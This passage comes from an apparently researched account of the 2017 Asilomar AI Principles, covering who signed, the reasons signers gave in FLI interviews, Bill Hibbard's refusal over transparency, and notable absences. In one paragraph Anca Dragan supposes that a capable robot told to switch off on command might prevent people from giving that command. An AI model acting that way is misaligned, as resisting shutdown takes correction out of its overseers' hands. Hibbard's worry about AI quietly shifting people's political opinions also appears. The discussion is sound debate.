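None of this suggests that anyone signed insincerely. Russell had been warning about long-term AI risk for years and worked with FLI because he agreed with it, so nobody learned anything new from his signature. The signatures of Barto, Schölkopf and Kaelbling are better evidence that the list was acceptable outside FLI's own circle, because in early 2017 few people could have confidently predicted what they thought of a list of principles that mentioned existential risk.

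It is unclear how well the professors' signatures reflect senior opinion, because FLI has not published how many people of similar standing it approached. Six signatures would be strong evidence if it had asked ten such professors, but weak evidence if it had asked three hundred.

Nilsson and Barto were also better witnesses because they had retired. In 2015, Bengio had worried that talk of extreme danger would scare off investors and students. Someone who no longer needed either could sign with less concern for whether it looked good or bad.

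### People who disagreed about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the signers most worried about long-term AI risk, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Yudkowsky had co-founded it, and Soares was its executive director. MIRI existed because its staff thought superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless researchers first solved some very hard technical problems. Both men spoke at Asilomar, where Yudkowsky was on a panel with Amodei about what could go wrong with AGI.

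Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the same list. The Future of Life Institute published his doubts along with his support. He agreed with principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to AI, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. Weld was "much more worried about job loss" than about Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville considered the same principle and concluded that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible, and prepare for that.

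Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, who also signed, worked mainly on the harm that existing or imminent robots could do. Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, England, had spent much of his career building robots. Sharkey, a retired professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, was a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. They could find much to support in the thirteen principles on ethics and values, but signing meant endorsing the other ten as well.

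By signing the principles, Winfield and Sharkey endorsed a statement about superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed one about judicial transparency. Each of them presumably signed because of some principles and merely accepted others. Without knowing more about a signer, a reader can't tell whether principle 21 was a main reason for signing or something the signer accepted in order to support principle 18.

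Blue and Hogan criticize the principles as a way of promoting longtermism, roughly the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and say the list reflects FLI's own longtermist beliefs. This has some merit as an account of FLI's intentions, given its founders' aims, but it describes the signatories less well because their opinions varied. Weld, for example, complained in his interview with FLI that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more pressing problems, an unlikely complaint from someone recruited to longtermism.

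FLI quoted nine signers and introduced them all as AI researchers, but one of them, Kay Firth-Butterfield, was not a computer scientist. She was an adjunct professor of law who ran an AI organisation in Austin, Texas. FLI also put law professors in the researchers' column of the displayed list. Anyone who wants to know whether technical experts believed in long-term AI risk would have to exclude such people from the count.

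### Public figures

Hawking, a Cambridge cosmologist who had been warning about AI in public since 2014, was the most famous scientist on the list. Anthony Romero, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union, which defends constitutional rights in court, also signed. So did Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience who had given a popular talk in 2016 on the danger of losing control of AI. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and his wife, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, signed too. All of these except Hawking had been at Asilomar. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* also lists the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven and the British technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as signatories.

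Donald Knuth is also listed as a signatory, though AI was never his field. He wrote the multi-volume *The Art of Computer Programming*, which he began in the 1960s and is still writing, and many programmers would call him the greatest living computer scientist. It is unclear how his name was added, because he gave up email in 1990 and FLI now says that it verifies every signature by email. His secretary may have handled it, FLI may have reached him some other way, or its checks in 2017 may have been looser than the ones it describes today. Somebody could also have entered his name without asking him, though FLI's staff would have had good reason to check such a famous name.

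The famous signers brought the campaign a great deal of publicity. Early reports by GeekWire, Newsweek, Inverse and Gizmodo Australia together name eight signers. All four name Musk and Hawking, the only signers mentioned in Grebey's Inverse report. The other six are Hassabis, Kurzweil, Tallinn, Calo, Lee and Ermon. Ermon, then an assistant professor, is the only university AI researcher among the eight. None of the four reports names Russell, Bengio or LeCun as signers, though each knew far more about AI than Musk or Hawking did.

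This was a mixed result for FLI. Part of the purpose may have been to show that the people who built AI took its risks seriously, but the coverage featured two men whom critics such as Naam had already dismissed for not building it. Several hundred AI researchers had signed by then, but most of the stories gave only their number, and the Inverse article named none of them.

The publicity must also have led some people to sign because they admired Musk or Hawking, and each of their signatures counted as much toward the total as a machine learning professor's.

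The public figures' signatures add no evidence of what experts thought about long-term AI risk. Hawking understood the mathematics of black holes better than almost anyone, but this gave him no special knowledge of what neural networks would be able to do in thirty years. Romero's expertise did cover part of the list, since principle 8 calls for explanations that humans can audit when an AI system takes part in a judicial decision, and principles 12 and 13 are about privacy and liberty. His signature is decent evidence that a leading civil liberties lawyer found those three sensible, but it is no evidence about principle 22, on recursive self-improvement. It also did not commit the ACLU, for the same reasons that Dean's did not commit Google.

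Blue and Hogan think the principles deserve scrutiny because of "the large number of wealthy and powerful signatories", and they argue that the Asilomar process helped the technology industry keep control of how governments regulate AI. "Large number" is doubtful, as the rich and powerful can hardly have been more than a small fraction of the 5,720 people who signed. But a few dozen were enough to get the attention of journalists and politicians, so the criticism does not really depend on the number.

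Descriptions of the signers became more flattering over time. FLI's 2018 announcement names eleven people, including Gordon-Levitt and Romero, and then refers to "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". By FLI's own count at the time, about two-thirds of the signers were not AI researchers, and the form required no proof of expertise. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) goes further, describing the 3,923 other endorsers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". Some of them were, but anyone with an email address could sign.

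## What signers said they were agreeing to

FLI did not ask people for a reason when they signed. The best evidence of what they meant is 15 interviews that Ariel Conn, who worked for FLI, published between January and July 2017. Conn usually asked interviewees why they had signed, then went through a handful of the principles one at a time. FLI dates four of the interviews to 19 January, eleven days before the public launch, so at least a few attendees had apparently signed by then.

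The interviewees are a small and unusual sample. FLI picked them, and nearly all had been its guests at Asilomar. They may have toned down their objections because they were talking to an FLI employee about a list they had endorsed. Many still objected, and FLI published what they said. Their doubts are easier to trust than their praise because FLI had no obvious reason to want doubts on its website.

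### Reasons for signing

In Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), Bengio said he wanted to "send a message", although he did not agree with all the wording. He felt that journalists and decision-makers misunderstood researchers like him, and that researchers had some authority and should use it. He agreed with Conn that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference.

One of Bengio's objections was that "assured" is too strong a word in principle 10, under which people should be able to feel assured that highly autonomous AI systems will act in line with human values. He said that some human values are innate, and that machines may not be able to learn them from data or philosophers to find them by introspection. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best. He also doubted that anyone could always explain an AI system's decisions, and worried that a strict demand for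 explanations might keep machine learning out of public use. Principle 8, which Bengio endorsed by signing, includes such a demand for judicial decisions. The interview includes no comments from him on principles 19 to 23.

Anca Dragan, an assistant professor at Berkeley who worked on robots that interact with people, signed to support "thinking more carefully" about the technology and its effects. In Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), she worried about turning the principles into policies. She argued that laws, like goals for robots, are hard to write because nobody can imagine every situation in which they will apply.

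Walsh, who had announced the weapons letter with Russell, found it "hard to disagree with many of the principles" but thought there were too many of them. He complained in Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017) that some applied to any research. He said Principle 20, on planning for a profound change, would have been just as true of the steam engine or fire. He wanted a few general principles, like those in the US Constitution, which he thought would be more likely to still be useful in 50 or 200 years.

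Lin, the philosopher, supported the list because he thought somebody needed to consolidate the separate proposals published by Stanford, the IEEE and the White House. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he described FLI's list as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier ones. A person could hold this view of how FLI compiled the list without having any opinion on superintelligence.

Other signers had similarly modest aims. In Conn's *Stefano Ermon Interview* (2017), Ermon said he thought the list "seemed balanced" and hoped that signing would bring slightly more attention to the issues. Firth-Butterfield connected her signature with her work helping to develop ethical standards at the IEEE in the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*. In Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), Rossi spoke of signing "at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously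 agreed on", although signers could not endorse only those principles.

Yampolskiy was far more pessimistic than any of these people. He expected humans to lose all control of superintelligent systems once they appeared. Yet he said in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) that he signed because the world should see leaders in the field taking the issues seriously. Bengio could have given much the same reason. So even a signer's stated reason is a poor guide to how worried they were, and their comments on the longer-term principles are more useful.

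### Different grounds for accepting principle 19

Weld said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles and thought the list did not reflect that some were much more important than others. He signed because he thought the spirit of the list was right. He had also signed FLI's research letter two years earlier, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

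Weld agreed with principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to AI, because as a scientist he was against strong or unjustified assumptions about anything. But he called its hint of an immediate danger from superhuman AI a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. Besides job loss, he mentioned a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans, which worried him much more than a system deciding to do so on its own. He also told FLI that "a number of people at the workshop" believed in the immediate danger. FLI cut those words when it quoted the passage in its article on the drafting, so the article's readers would not learn from it that Weld disagreed with other attendees.

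Yampolskiy accepted the same principle but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. A good code should withstand an attacker who knows how the system works and has far more computing power than anyone is likely to have, so it is also secure against weaker attackers. Yampolskiy argued that people who prepare for the most capable AI possible "will still be in great shape" if they are wrong.

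This argument is convincing if preparation takes little attention away from other problems. But Weld complained that it would divert some of researchers' and politicians' limited attention from unemployment and misuse. Yampolskiy did not address that objection in the interview.

Both IBM signers were hopeful about the lack of limits. In Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017), Banavar said he wanted no "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Rossi favoured systems that help people think over systems that replace them, and told Conn that she saw no upper limit to what people and machines could do together. Neither mentioned safety as a reason for accepting the principle.

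Selman, the Cornell computer scientist, came closest to the principle's actual wording. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he thought it wrong to assume either that AI would reach superhuman ability or that it could not. He noted that progress had stalled before and might stall again. In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), Conn drew the much stronger conclusion that, until there is concrete evidence, it is safer to assume that there are no upper limits and to plan accordingly. That is close to Yampolskiy's opinion, but Weld and Selman had not agreed to it.

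### What they made of existential risk

Of the first nine people Conn interviewed, only Weld, Yampolskiy and Dragan commented on principle 21, which mentions existential risk. All nine discussed principle 15, on sharing prosperity, and eight discussed principle 12, on privacy. Conn asked Rossi which principles interested her, so the interviewees may have had some choice about which to discuss. If they did, existential risk was not the main concern for most of them, though Conn may have asked some of them about other things.

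Weld began his answer with "How could I disagree?", reasoning that nobody thinks people should ignore the risks of a technology. But he objected to what he took to be the premise, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk, and didn't believe people should spend very much time worrying about that. He took smaller catastrophes more seriously, and thought they depended less on a system's intelligence than on how much power people gave it. His example was Knight Capital's automated trading system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The trading system was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, but AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. Still, Weld told FLI that he applauded research on AGI and thought some people should do it.

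Selman wanted much the same division of labour but was less grudging about it. He was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero, and the consequences could be very large, so he thought part of the research community should study it even if the danger was far off, though he told Conn that not everybody needed to. Two years earlier he had told *Popular Science* that superintelligence was not that big a worry. The two remarks are compatible, so signing the principles did not necessarily mean a change of mind.

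Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability of extinction matters a great deal when multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Lin was suspicious of this calculation. He told Conn that if a disaster would affect everyone but had a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, the enormous stakes would "break the formula every time".

Principle 21 requires efforts "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact. Lin agreed with the principle in general, but asked whether this meant the risk's probability, the damage it could do, or the two multiplied together. Different answers could lead to completely different policies. Even if the two are multiplied, the result depends on whom one counts. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so at Lin's probability of one in 100 million, the expected loss from a disaster that killed them all would be 75 lives, which would justify only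 a modest effort. If someone also counts future generations, and guesses that there could be 10 million billion people in them, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and hardly any effort would be too great.

Soares, the head of MIRI, thought principle 21 was too weak. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), he argued that the attention a risk gets should depend on how much good that attention will do. If a hundred researchers could halve a moderate risk but barely reduce a larger one, Soares would have them work on the moderate risk, whereas principle 21, read literally, favours the larger. He also pointed out that the principle doesn't include the claim that the usual methods of designing very capable AI would themselves pose an appreciable existential risk. He proposed replacing it with a statement that machines with human-level abilities to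 learn and plan would pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled. Some other signers might well have refused to sign that version.

Dragan's comment on principle 21 was that people are already bad at specifying what they want from a machine, so it may follow its instructions and still do something they never intended. She thought that a sufficiently intelligent robot ordered to switch off whenever someone told it to might find a way to stop people from telling it, though she didn't expect robots to revolt. She told Conn that her colleagues at Berkeley wanted to build machines that were uncertain about their own goals and treated what people said or did as evidence of what those people really wanted.

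Walsh also thought that AI systems already had the wrong values. He mentioned Tay, a chatbot whose values about racism and sexism did not match its community's, and a criminal sentencing program that he said discriminated against black people. He hoped that solutions for "stupid AI systems" would become components of solutions for intelligent ones. Rossi agreed with him that the problem needed solving now, whether or not superintelligence ever came. For these three, working on today's failures was partly a way of preparing for later ones, so classifying each as worried about either the present or the long term would be misleading.

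### One signature for 23 statements

A signature could mean that someone thought long-term AI risk was serious, thought it deserved some study, or simply wished the project well, and all signatures counted equally toward the total. Yampolskiy and Soares clearly thought the risk was serious. Selman thought it deserved study, and so did Weld, with less enthusiasm. Ermon's and Firth-Butterfield's reasons for signing required only goodwill, although either may also have been worried.

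LeCun, Hassabis and Altman were much more powerful, but none of them seems to have explained in public why he signed, and none is among FLI's 15 interviewees. LeCun's later statements make it unlikely that he signed out of fear. He argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that AI lacks the survival instinct that leads to a drive to dominate, because it never had to evolve. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he later called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In 2015, however, he had favoured thinking about precautions, so he could have signed because he thought the subject deserved some study, or because of an unrelated principle.

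FLI let people sign only the whole list, so those who disliked part of it had to weigh that part against the rest. Several interviewees did so. Banavar, for instance, agreed with principle 15 but wanted to reword it so that the prosperity from AI would be "available as an opportunity" to the broadest population, which is a weaker commitment than sharing it. A signature therefore doesn't establish that the signer accepted each principle as written.

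The conference survey gives a sense of how large the problem could be. FLI reported that at least 90% of participants supported each principle, but not how many supported all 23. If support for each was exactly 90%, participants rejected an average of 2.3 principles each. The share who accepted the whole list could then be anywhere from 90%, if the same tenth of participants rejected every principle, to zero, if everyone rejected two or three. If the objections were independent, meaning that rejecting one principle made a person neither more nor less likely to reject another, the share would be 0.9 to the 23rd power, or about 9%, which is about 13 people at a conference of 150.

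The result depends heavily on the exact level of support:

| Support for each principle | Average number rejected per person | Lowest possible share accepting all 23 | Share if objections were independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 95% | 1.15 | 0% | 31% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.23 | 77% | 79% | 99% |

These limits are illustrative and cover only the conference participants, not the thousands who signed later. The true share at the conference was probably higher than the figure that assumes independence, because someone who disliked one principle about superintelligence would tend to dislike the others too.

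The same arithmetic also gives a more encouraging result for FLI. If no more than 10% of participants rejected each of the five longer-term principles, then at least 90% accepted principle 21 and at least half accepted all five, since no more than 50% could have rejected one or more. The survey is better evidence of support for principle 21 than the signatures are, because participants judged that principle by itself. But they were about 150 people whom FLI had invited.

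### The case for broad wording

FLI wanted a list that people who disagreed with each other could sign. Before the conference, its organisers collected many views on how to manage AI and looked for "areas of overlap". In FLI's February 2017 newsletter, they said they hoped the principles would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". Blue and Hogan, who find many of the principles vague, call them a voluntary commitment by the signers. That description seems too strong for goals that FLI called aspirational, and Dragan did not want anyone to turn them directly into policy.

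Joshua Greene, an experimental psychologist and philosopher, defended this approach in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017). He said the difficulty was making the principles general enough for people to agree on without making them empty. He thought it was valuable to declare early that the power of AI should belong to everybody. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would get that power first, so few people had a strong selfish reason to object. Whoever got it might feel differently. If Greene was right, a broad statement could do some good even if its signers disagreed about the size of the risk.

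The signatures are still some evidence of belief, despite the broad wording. Principle 21 contains the words "catastrophic or existential risks", and anyone who found them absurd or embarrassing could have refused to sign, as some people did for other reasons. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, declined because no principle called for transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems, the subject of *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. Weld signed even though he noticed a premise in principle 21 that he rejected, so he must have found the mention of existential risk at least tolerable in a public document with his name on it. It is harder to infer this about someone who signed after seeing a headline about Musk and an arms race, because they may not have read as far as principle 21.

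## Who did not sign, and what is known of their reasons

Most people who worked on AI in 2017 did not sign the principles, and very few of them explained why. Some never saw the list. Others saw it and did nothing, disliked part of it, or never signed petitions of any kind. A missing name looks the same in all these cases, so it is only safe to say that someone refused if they announced it, as Bill Hibbard did.

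### Hibbard's refusal

Hibbard (2017) gave his reasons for not signing in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* on 1 February, two days after the public launch. He had retired from the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center in 2004 to write and speak about AI full time, according to the alumni magazine *On Wisconsin*.

Hibbard began with principles 7 and 8, which call for explanations when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He thought both were helpful but "much too narrow". Each applies only once somebody knows there is something to investigate, such as an injury or a court case. He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. If an AI system slowly changed someone's political opinions, for example, that person might never know there was any harm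 to investigate. He therefore wanted everyone to know the "purpose and means" of every advanced AI system, meaning what it is for and how it works.

Hibbard refused to sign, although he believed more about the future of AI than signing required. He read principles 19 and 20 as describing AI's "unlimited potential" to transform life on Earth, and wrote that this was correct. Principle 19 only warns against strong assumptions about upper limits. Weld did sign, despite complaining that talk of superhuman AI was a distraction.

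Hibbard next argued that the principles were vague. Principles 10 and 11 call for AI that conforms with human values, but people's interests conflict, and neither principle has a rule for deciding between them. Principle 17 is about protecting the processes on which the health of society depends, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. Without disclosure, Hibbard argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle these questions reasonably, and to follow the principles at all. He thought history gave many examples of such trust being misplaced.

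Greene had defended broad wording as a way to get people to agree early. Hibbard argued that it also leaves the details to whoever builds the systems, and that outsiders can't object to choices they never hear about. This is a better argument than the common complaint that the principles are platitudes.

Some of Hibbard's examples depend on reading the principles ungenerously. He thought developers could satisfy principles 14 and 15, on sharing the benefits of AI, with subsistence payments to people who had lost their jobs, while the owners of large AI systems became enormously rich. A defender could reply that this is hardly sharing prosperity "broadly", but the text sets no minimum. Hibbard also objected that principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate but not over how others use it. "Control" could well include use, but the wording leaves this unclear, which supports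 his complaint about ambiguity.

Hibbard approved of principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and had signed the 2015 weapons letter. But he also expected AI races in economics and politics, and the political race seems to have worried him most. Internet companies already gave away services and charged clients to put persuasive messages in them. He imagined companies doing the same with superintelligent talking companions, which children would learn to speak from and which could create extreme peer pressure to conform.

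Hibbard answered two objections. The first was that publishing how AI works would help malicious people build it. Scott Alexander had made a version of this argument in a 2015 post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had replied to it. Hibbard thought that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build the first human-level AI, and that their systems would be hard to hide because they would use so many resources and have to interact with the world to learn. He therefore expected governments to be able to find and stop secret projects. He also thought that respectable developers needed watching, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to conceal what its emissions software did.

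The second objection was that developers would lose their competitive advantage. Hibbard accepted that many would say so, but thought the stakes for humanity were more important.

Hibbard's answer to the first objection depends on human-level AI remaining expensive. If it became cheap to run soon after the first systems appeared, anyone with the published methods could use them without attracting much attention. He thought such a rapid fall in cost unlikely, partly because of how connections between neurons increase with the size of mammal brains. The analogy is interesting but gives little support for a policy.

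Finally, Hibbard wrote that signing the principles "indicates acceptance of this omission and hence I will not sign". This is the most debatable step in his argument. FLI's form does not require signers to agree that the list is complete, and Bengio and Weld signed despite objecting to some of its wording. Hibbard had signed the weapons letter, which contained no general duty of disclosure either. He could fairly have replied that the letter covered a single subject, while a list of 23 principles looks like a complete code, so a gap in it is more likely to seem deliberate.

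Ben Goertzel, who worked on artificial general intelligence, agreed with Hibbard about disclosure but signed the principles. The two had written *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* with three colleagues in 2016, and had launched a petition for openness about "what AI is used for and how it works". They argued that openness would let outside scientists find flaws in AI systems, as programmers do with Linux, and let people notice and resist attempts to manipulate them. Goertzel still held this view in 2018, when he praised Hibbard's "clear understanding" of the need for transparency to On Wisconsin. He doesn't seem to have explained why he signed. Perhaps he thought the list was a useful start, but he can't have shared Hibbard's view that signing the list means accepting its omissions.

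Hibbard had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. He complained that he, Goertzel or the robotics entrepreneur David Hanson, who also co-wrote the 2016 article, could have argued there for a strong transparency principle. They would probably have failed, because FLI kept only principles with at least 90% support, so 16 opponents could block one at a conference of about 150 people. Several voters ran laboratories that would have had to publish their methods under such a principle.

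The attendees did discuss transparency, but in a different sense from Hibbard's. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, by Alexander, who attended, reported a recurring worry that modern machine learning systems can't give reasons for their choices. Disclosure alone would not solve that technical problem. A company could publish every line of code behind a parole decision and still be unable to tell the prisoner why the system had advised against release. Hibbard was mainly worried about secrecy, and a company could keep a system secret even if the system could explain each decision perfectly.

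His stated reason for refusing was evidently sincere, since he kept calling for transparency. In 2018 he told the alumni magazine that he wanted developers "to be required to disclose", and in *We Need AI Transparency*, an opinion piece he submitted to the *New York Times* in August 2019, he warned that AI would give whoever controlled the servers enormous power over society.

### Critics who did not announce a refusal

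Hibbard appears to be the only person who publicly refused to sign and gave reasons. Others criticised the principles, but this is poor evidence that they refused to sign, because several signers were critics too.

On the day that Hibbard published his refusal, the *Guardian* ran *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, by Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard (2017). Both study how societies govern new technology, and Maynard had been at Asilomar. They called the contents of the list "good stuff" but "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that nobody would oppose them. A person could hold this opinion and still sign, as Walsh did after telling FLI that some of the principles would apply to any research.

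The Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) devotes a chapter to criticism of all three parts of the list, then gives the group's own recommendations. The group said it was particularly interested in general or "strong" AI, so its objections, like Hibbard's, were not based on a belief that advanced AI was a fantasy.

### Prominent people missing from the displayed list

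A saved copy of the Future of Life Institute's full-list page contains no names, so the best available check is Sterling's August 2018 copy of the displayed list. The following eleven people are not on it, and none seems to have publicly explained why. Conn's programme and photo captions show which of them were connected with the conference.

| Person | Role in early 2017 | Connection with the conference |
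|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni | Chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI | On a panel about human-level AI |
| Andrew Ng | Chief scientist at Baidu | On a panel about automation and work |
| Kate Crawford | Researcher at Microsoft and MIT | On a panel about AI and law |
| Eric Horvitz | Senior researcher at Microsoft | On the organising committee; attendance unconfirmed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor at Toronto and researcher at Google | Not named |
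| Fei-Fei Li | Professor at Stanford and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud | Not named |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics entrepreneur and retired MIT professor | Not named |
| Gary Marcus | Professor at New York University and AI entrepreneur | Not named |
| Joanna Bryson | Computer scientist at the University of Bath | Not named |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Facebook | Not named |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft and philanthropist | Not named |

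The displayed list was a selection, so absence from it does not show that any of these people refused to sign. Any of them could be on the full list.

Etzioni, Ng and Crawford are the most interesting cases because they were at Asilomar, where FLI surveyed the participants about each principle, so they almost certainly knew about the list. If they didn't sign it, they are more likely to have chosen not to than someone like Hinton, who may never have read it.

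Etzioni's opinions were compatible with signing, though he is the easiest non-signer to suspect of disagreeing with the principles. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) quotes him as saying in 2018 that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But LeCun, who also thought fears of superintelligence were overblown, signed the principles, and Etzioni himself had signed FLI's research letter in 2015.

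Some attendees were clearly dissatisfied. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that reactions to the draft principles ranged from eye-rolling to strong emotional investment, and that people at some tables "did everything short of come to blows". He thought most of the principles were platitudes. He named nobody because the organisers discouraged accounts of who had said what. This policy probably made people more candid, but it also meant that if someone decided not to sign, others at their table were unlikely to report it.

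Many other people involved in the conference are missing from the displayed list. Google's co-founder Larry Page and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt are absent, as are the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber, Thomas Dietterich and Moshe Vardi. Krakovna, who co-founded FLI and helped to organise the conference, is also missing. She is very unlikely to have objected to her own institute's principles.

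Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the centre's readers that the leadership behind the principles was "encouraging" and congratulated FLI. But neither he nor the centre's co-founder Martin Rees is on the displayed list. They may have signed without FLI displaying their names, or supported the principles without filling in the form.

### How little a missing name proves

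There is some evidence that two of the missing people did sign. One is Ho John Lee of Microsoft, whom GeekWire named on the day of the launch. The list was still short, so the reporter had presumably seen Lee's name on it. Lee was not famous, so FLI had little reason to put him in a selection meant to impress visitors.

Nick Bostrom's absence is more surprising, because he was the best-known writer on superintelligence and had spoken at the conference. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Nick Bostrom*, he co-signed the 23 principles in 2017. This is weaker evidence than GeekWire's report, because an editor could have assumed that he signed, as may have happened with Amodei. If the article is right, FLI's display omitted a famous signer who was also one of the most relevant.

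A rough calculation shows how often someone missing from FLI's displayed list might have signed. If 50 of 100 prominent researchers signed and FLI displayed 80% of those signers, 40 researchers would appear on the list and 60 would be missing. Ten of those 60, or one in six, would have signed. If FLI displayed only half of the signers, 25 of the 75 missing researchers would have signed, or one in three. Nobody knows the real proportions. The 50 who did not sign would also include people who never opened FLI's email and people who agreed with all the principles but forgot to sign.

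Four of the missing people had ties to Microsoft: Horvitz, Crawford, Gates and Lee. If GeekWire was right about Lee, the company had no effective ban on its staff signing, though these ties might suggest that it discouraged them.

Opinions that people expressed elsewhere don't establish why they didn't sign, either. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios. Brooks debated Sam Harris in March 2018 at a conference hosted by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, and dismissed Harris's warning about a race to superintelligence as "something you have made up". Given these remarks, both reported by Metz, Zuckerberg and Brooks might have disliked principle 21, but neither remark was about the principles, and there is no record of FLI asking either man to sign.

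Gates was not on the 2018 list, but he had publicly expressed concern about superintelligence two years before the principles came out. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His absence from the list was therefore not a sign that he was unconcerned. Hinton also signed the 2023 statement, but by his own account he had recently become much more worried, so his signature doesn't show what he would have done in 2017.

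### China and Russia

FLI's counts do not break down signers by country, but the conference had few links with China or Russia. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander described the attendees as mostly Americans and Europeans. Some of them had good connections in their own governments, but he wrote that they lacked "the same kind of contacts" among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He thought such contacts might help defuse an AI arms race before it started, and asked Chinese and Russian AI scientists who read the blog to get in touch.

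The conference programme supports this description. Conn's schedule includes nobody from a Russian institution and only one person with a Chinese employer, Ng, who worked in California. All fifteen leading company signers worked for American firms or for DeepMind in London.

This matters most for principles that require rivals to cooperate, such as Principle 5 on safety standards and Principle 18 on autonomous weapons. American researchers who sign these have less reason to act on them if they think their Chinese counterparts have made no similar promise. The people who agreed on Principle 23, which says that superintelligence should benefit humanity and not "one state", came mainly from one group of allied states.

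Chinese and Russian researchers who did not sign may not have heard of the principles, so their absence does not show that they rejected them. The Future of Life Institute published Chinese and Russian translations, but these could only help people who already knew about the principles. Musk promoted the principles on Twitter, which the Chinese government blocks. The launch also fell during China's New Year holiday, from 27 January to 2 February 2017, so many Chinese researchers would have been away from work in the first few days, when signatures were arriving fastest.

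Some senior people in China did sign statements about AI risk later. A dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, among the signers of a statement produced at a meeting in Beijing the following year. AI had advanced a great deal by then, so these signatures don't prove that the same people would have signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, but they do suggest that the organisers' lack of contacts in China was at least part of the problem.

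## What the signatures showed about acceptance of long-term AI risk in 2017

Publishing the signatures may have made AI researchers more willing to discuss long-term risk, even if it changed nobody's mind. A researcher who had privately wondered about the subject could now point to LeCun, Bengio and Hassabis, who had all signed a list of principles that mentioned existential risk. The evidence for this effect is mostly anecdotal. Two surveys from 2016 bear on the separate question of how serious researchers thought the risk was.

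### How a public list can end a silence

Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose Ana and Ben, who work in the same department, are both interested in AI safety, but each assumes that the other would find this silly. Neither mentions it, and each takes the other's silence as confirmation. Then a friend tells each of them, in confidence, about the other. Each now knows that the other is interested, but neither knows that the other has learned the same about them.

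This still matters if they have to act separately. Suppose the head of department asks all staff to say by email whether they want a seminar on AI safety, and plans to read out the names of those who do. Ana would say yes if she expected someone else to. But she thinks Ben believes he is alone, so she expects him to say no, and she says no too. Ben reasons the same way. If they had instead found each other's names on a public list, and each could assume the other had seen it, both would have said yes.

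Some AI researchers seem to have hidden their interest in AI safety from each other. In his conference notes on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described a well-received talk at Asilomar about "breaking the taboo" on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. The story reached Alexander's readers third-hand and without names, so it doesn't show how many researchers were hiding such an interest.

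Metz reported that someone asked each of the nine members of the superintelligence panel whether superintelligence was possible. They all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no, and the audience laughed. The joke worked because Musk's real view was common knowledge: everyone in the room knew it and knew that the others did too.

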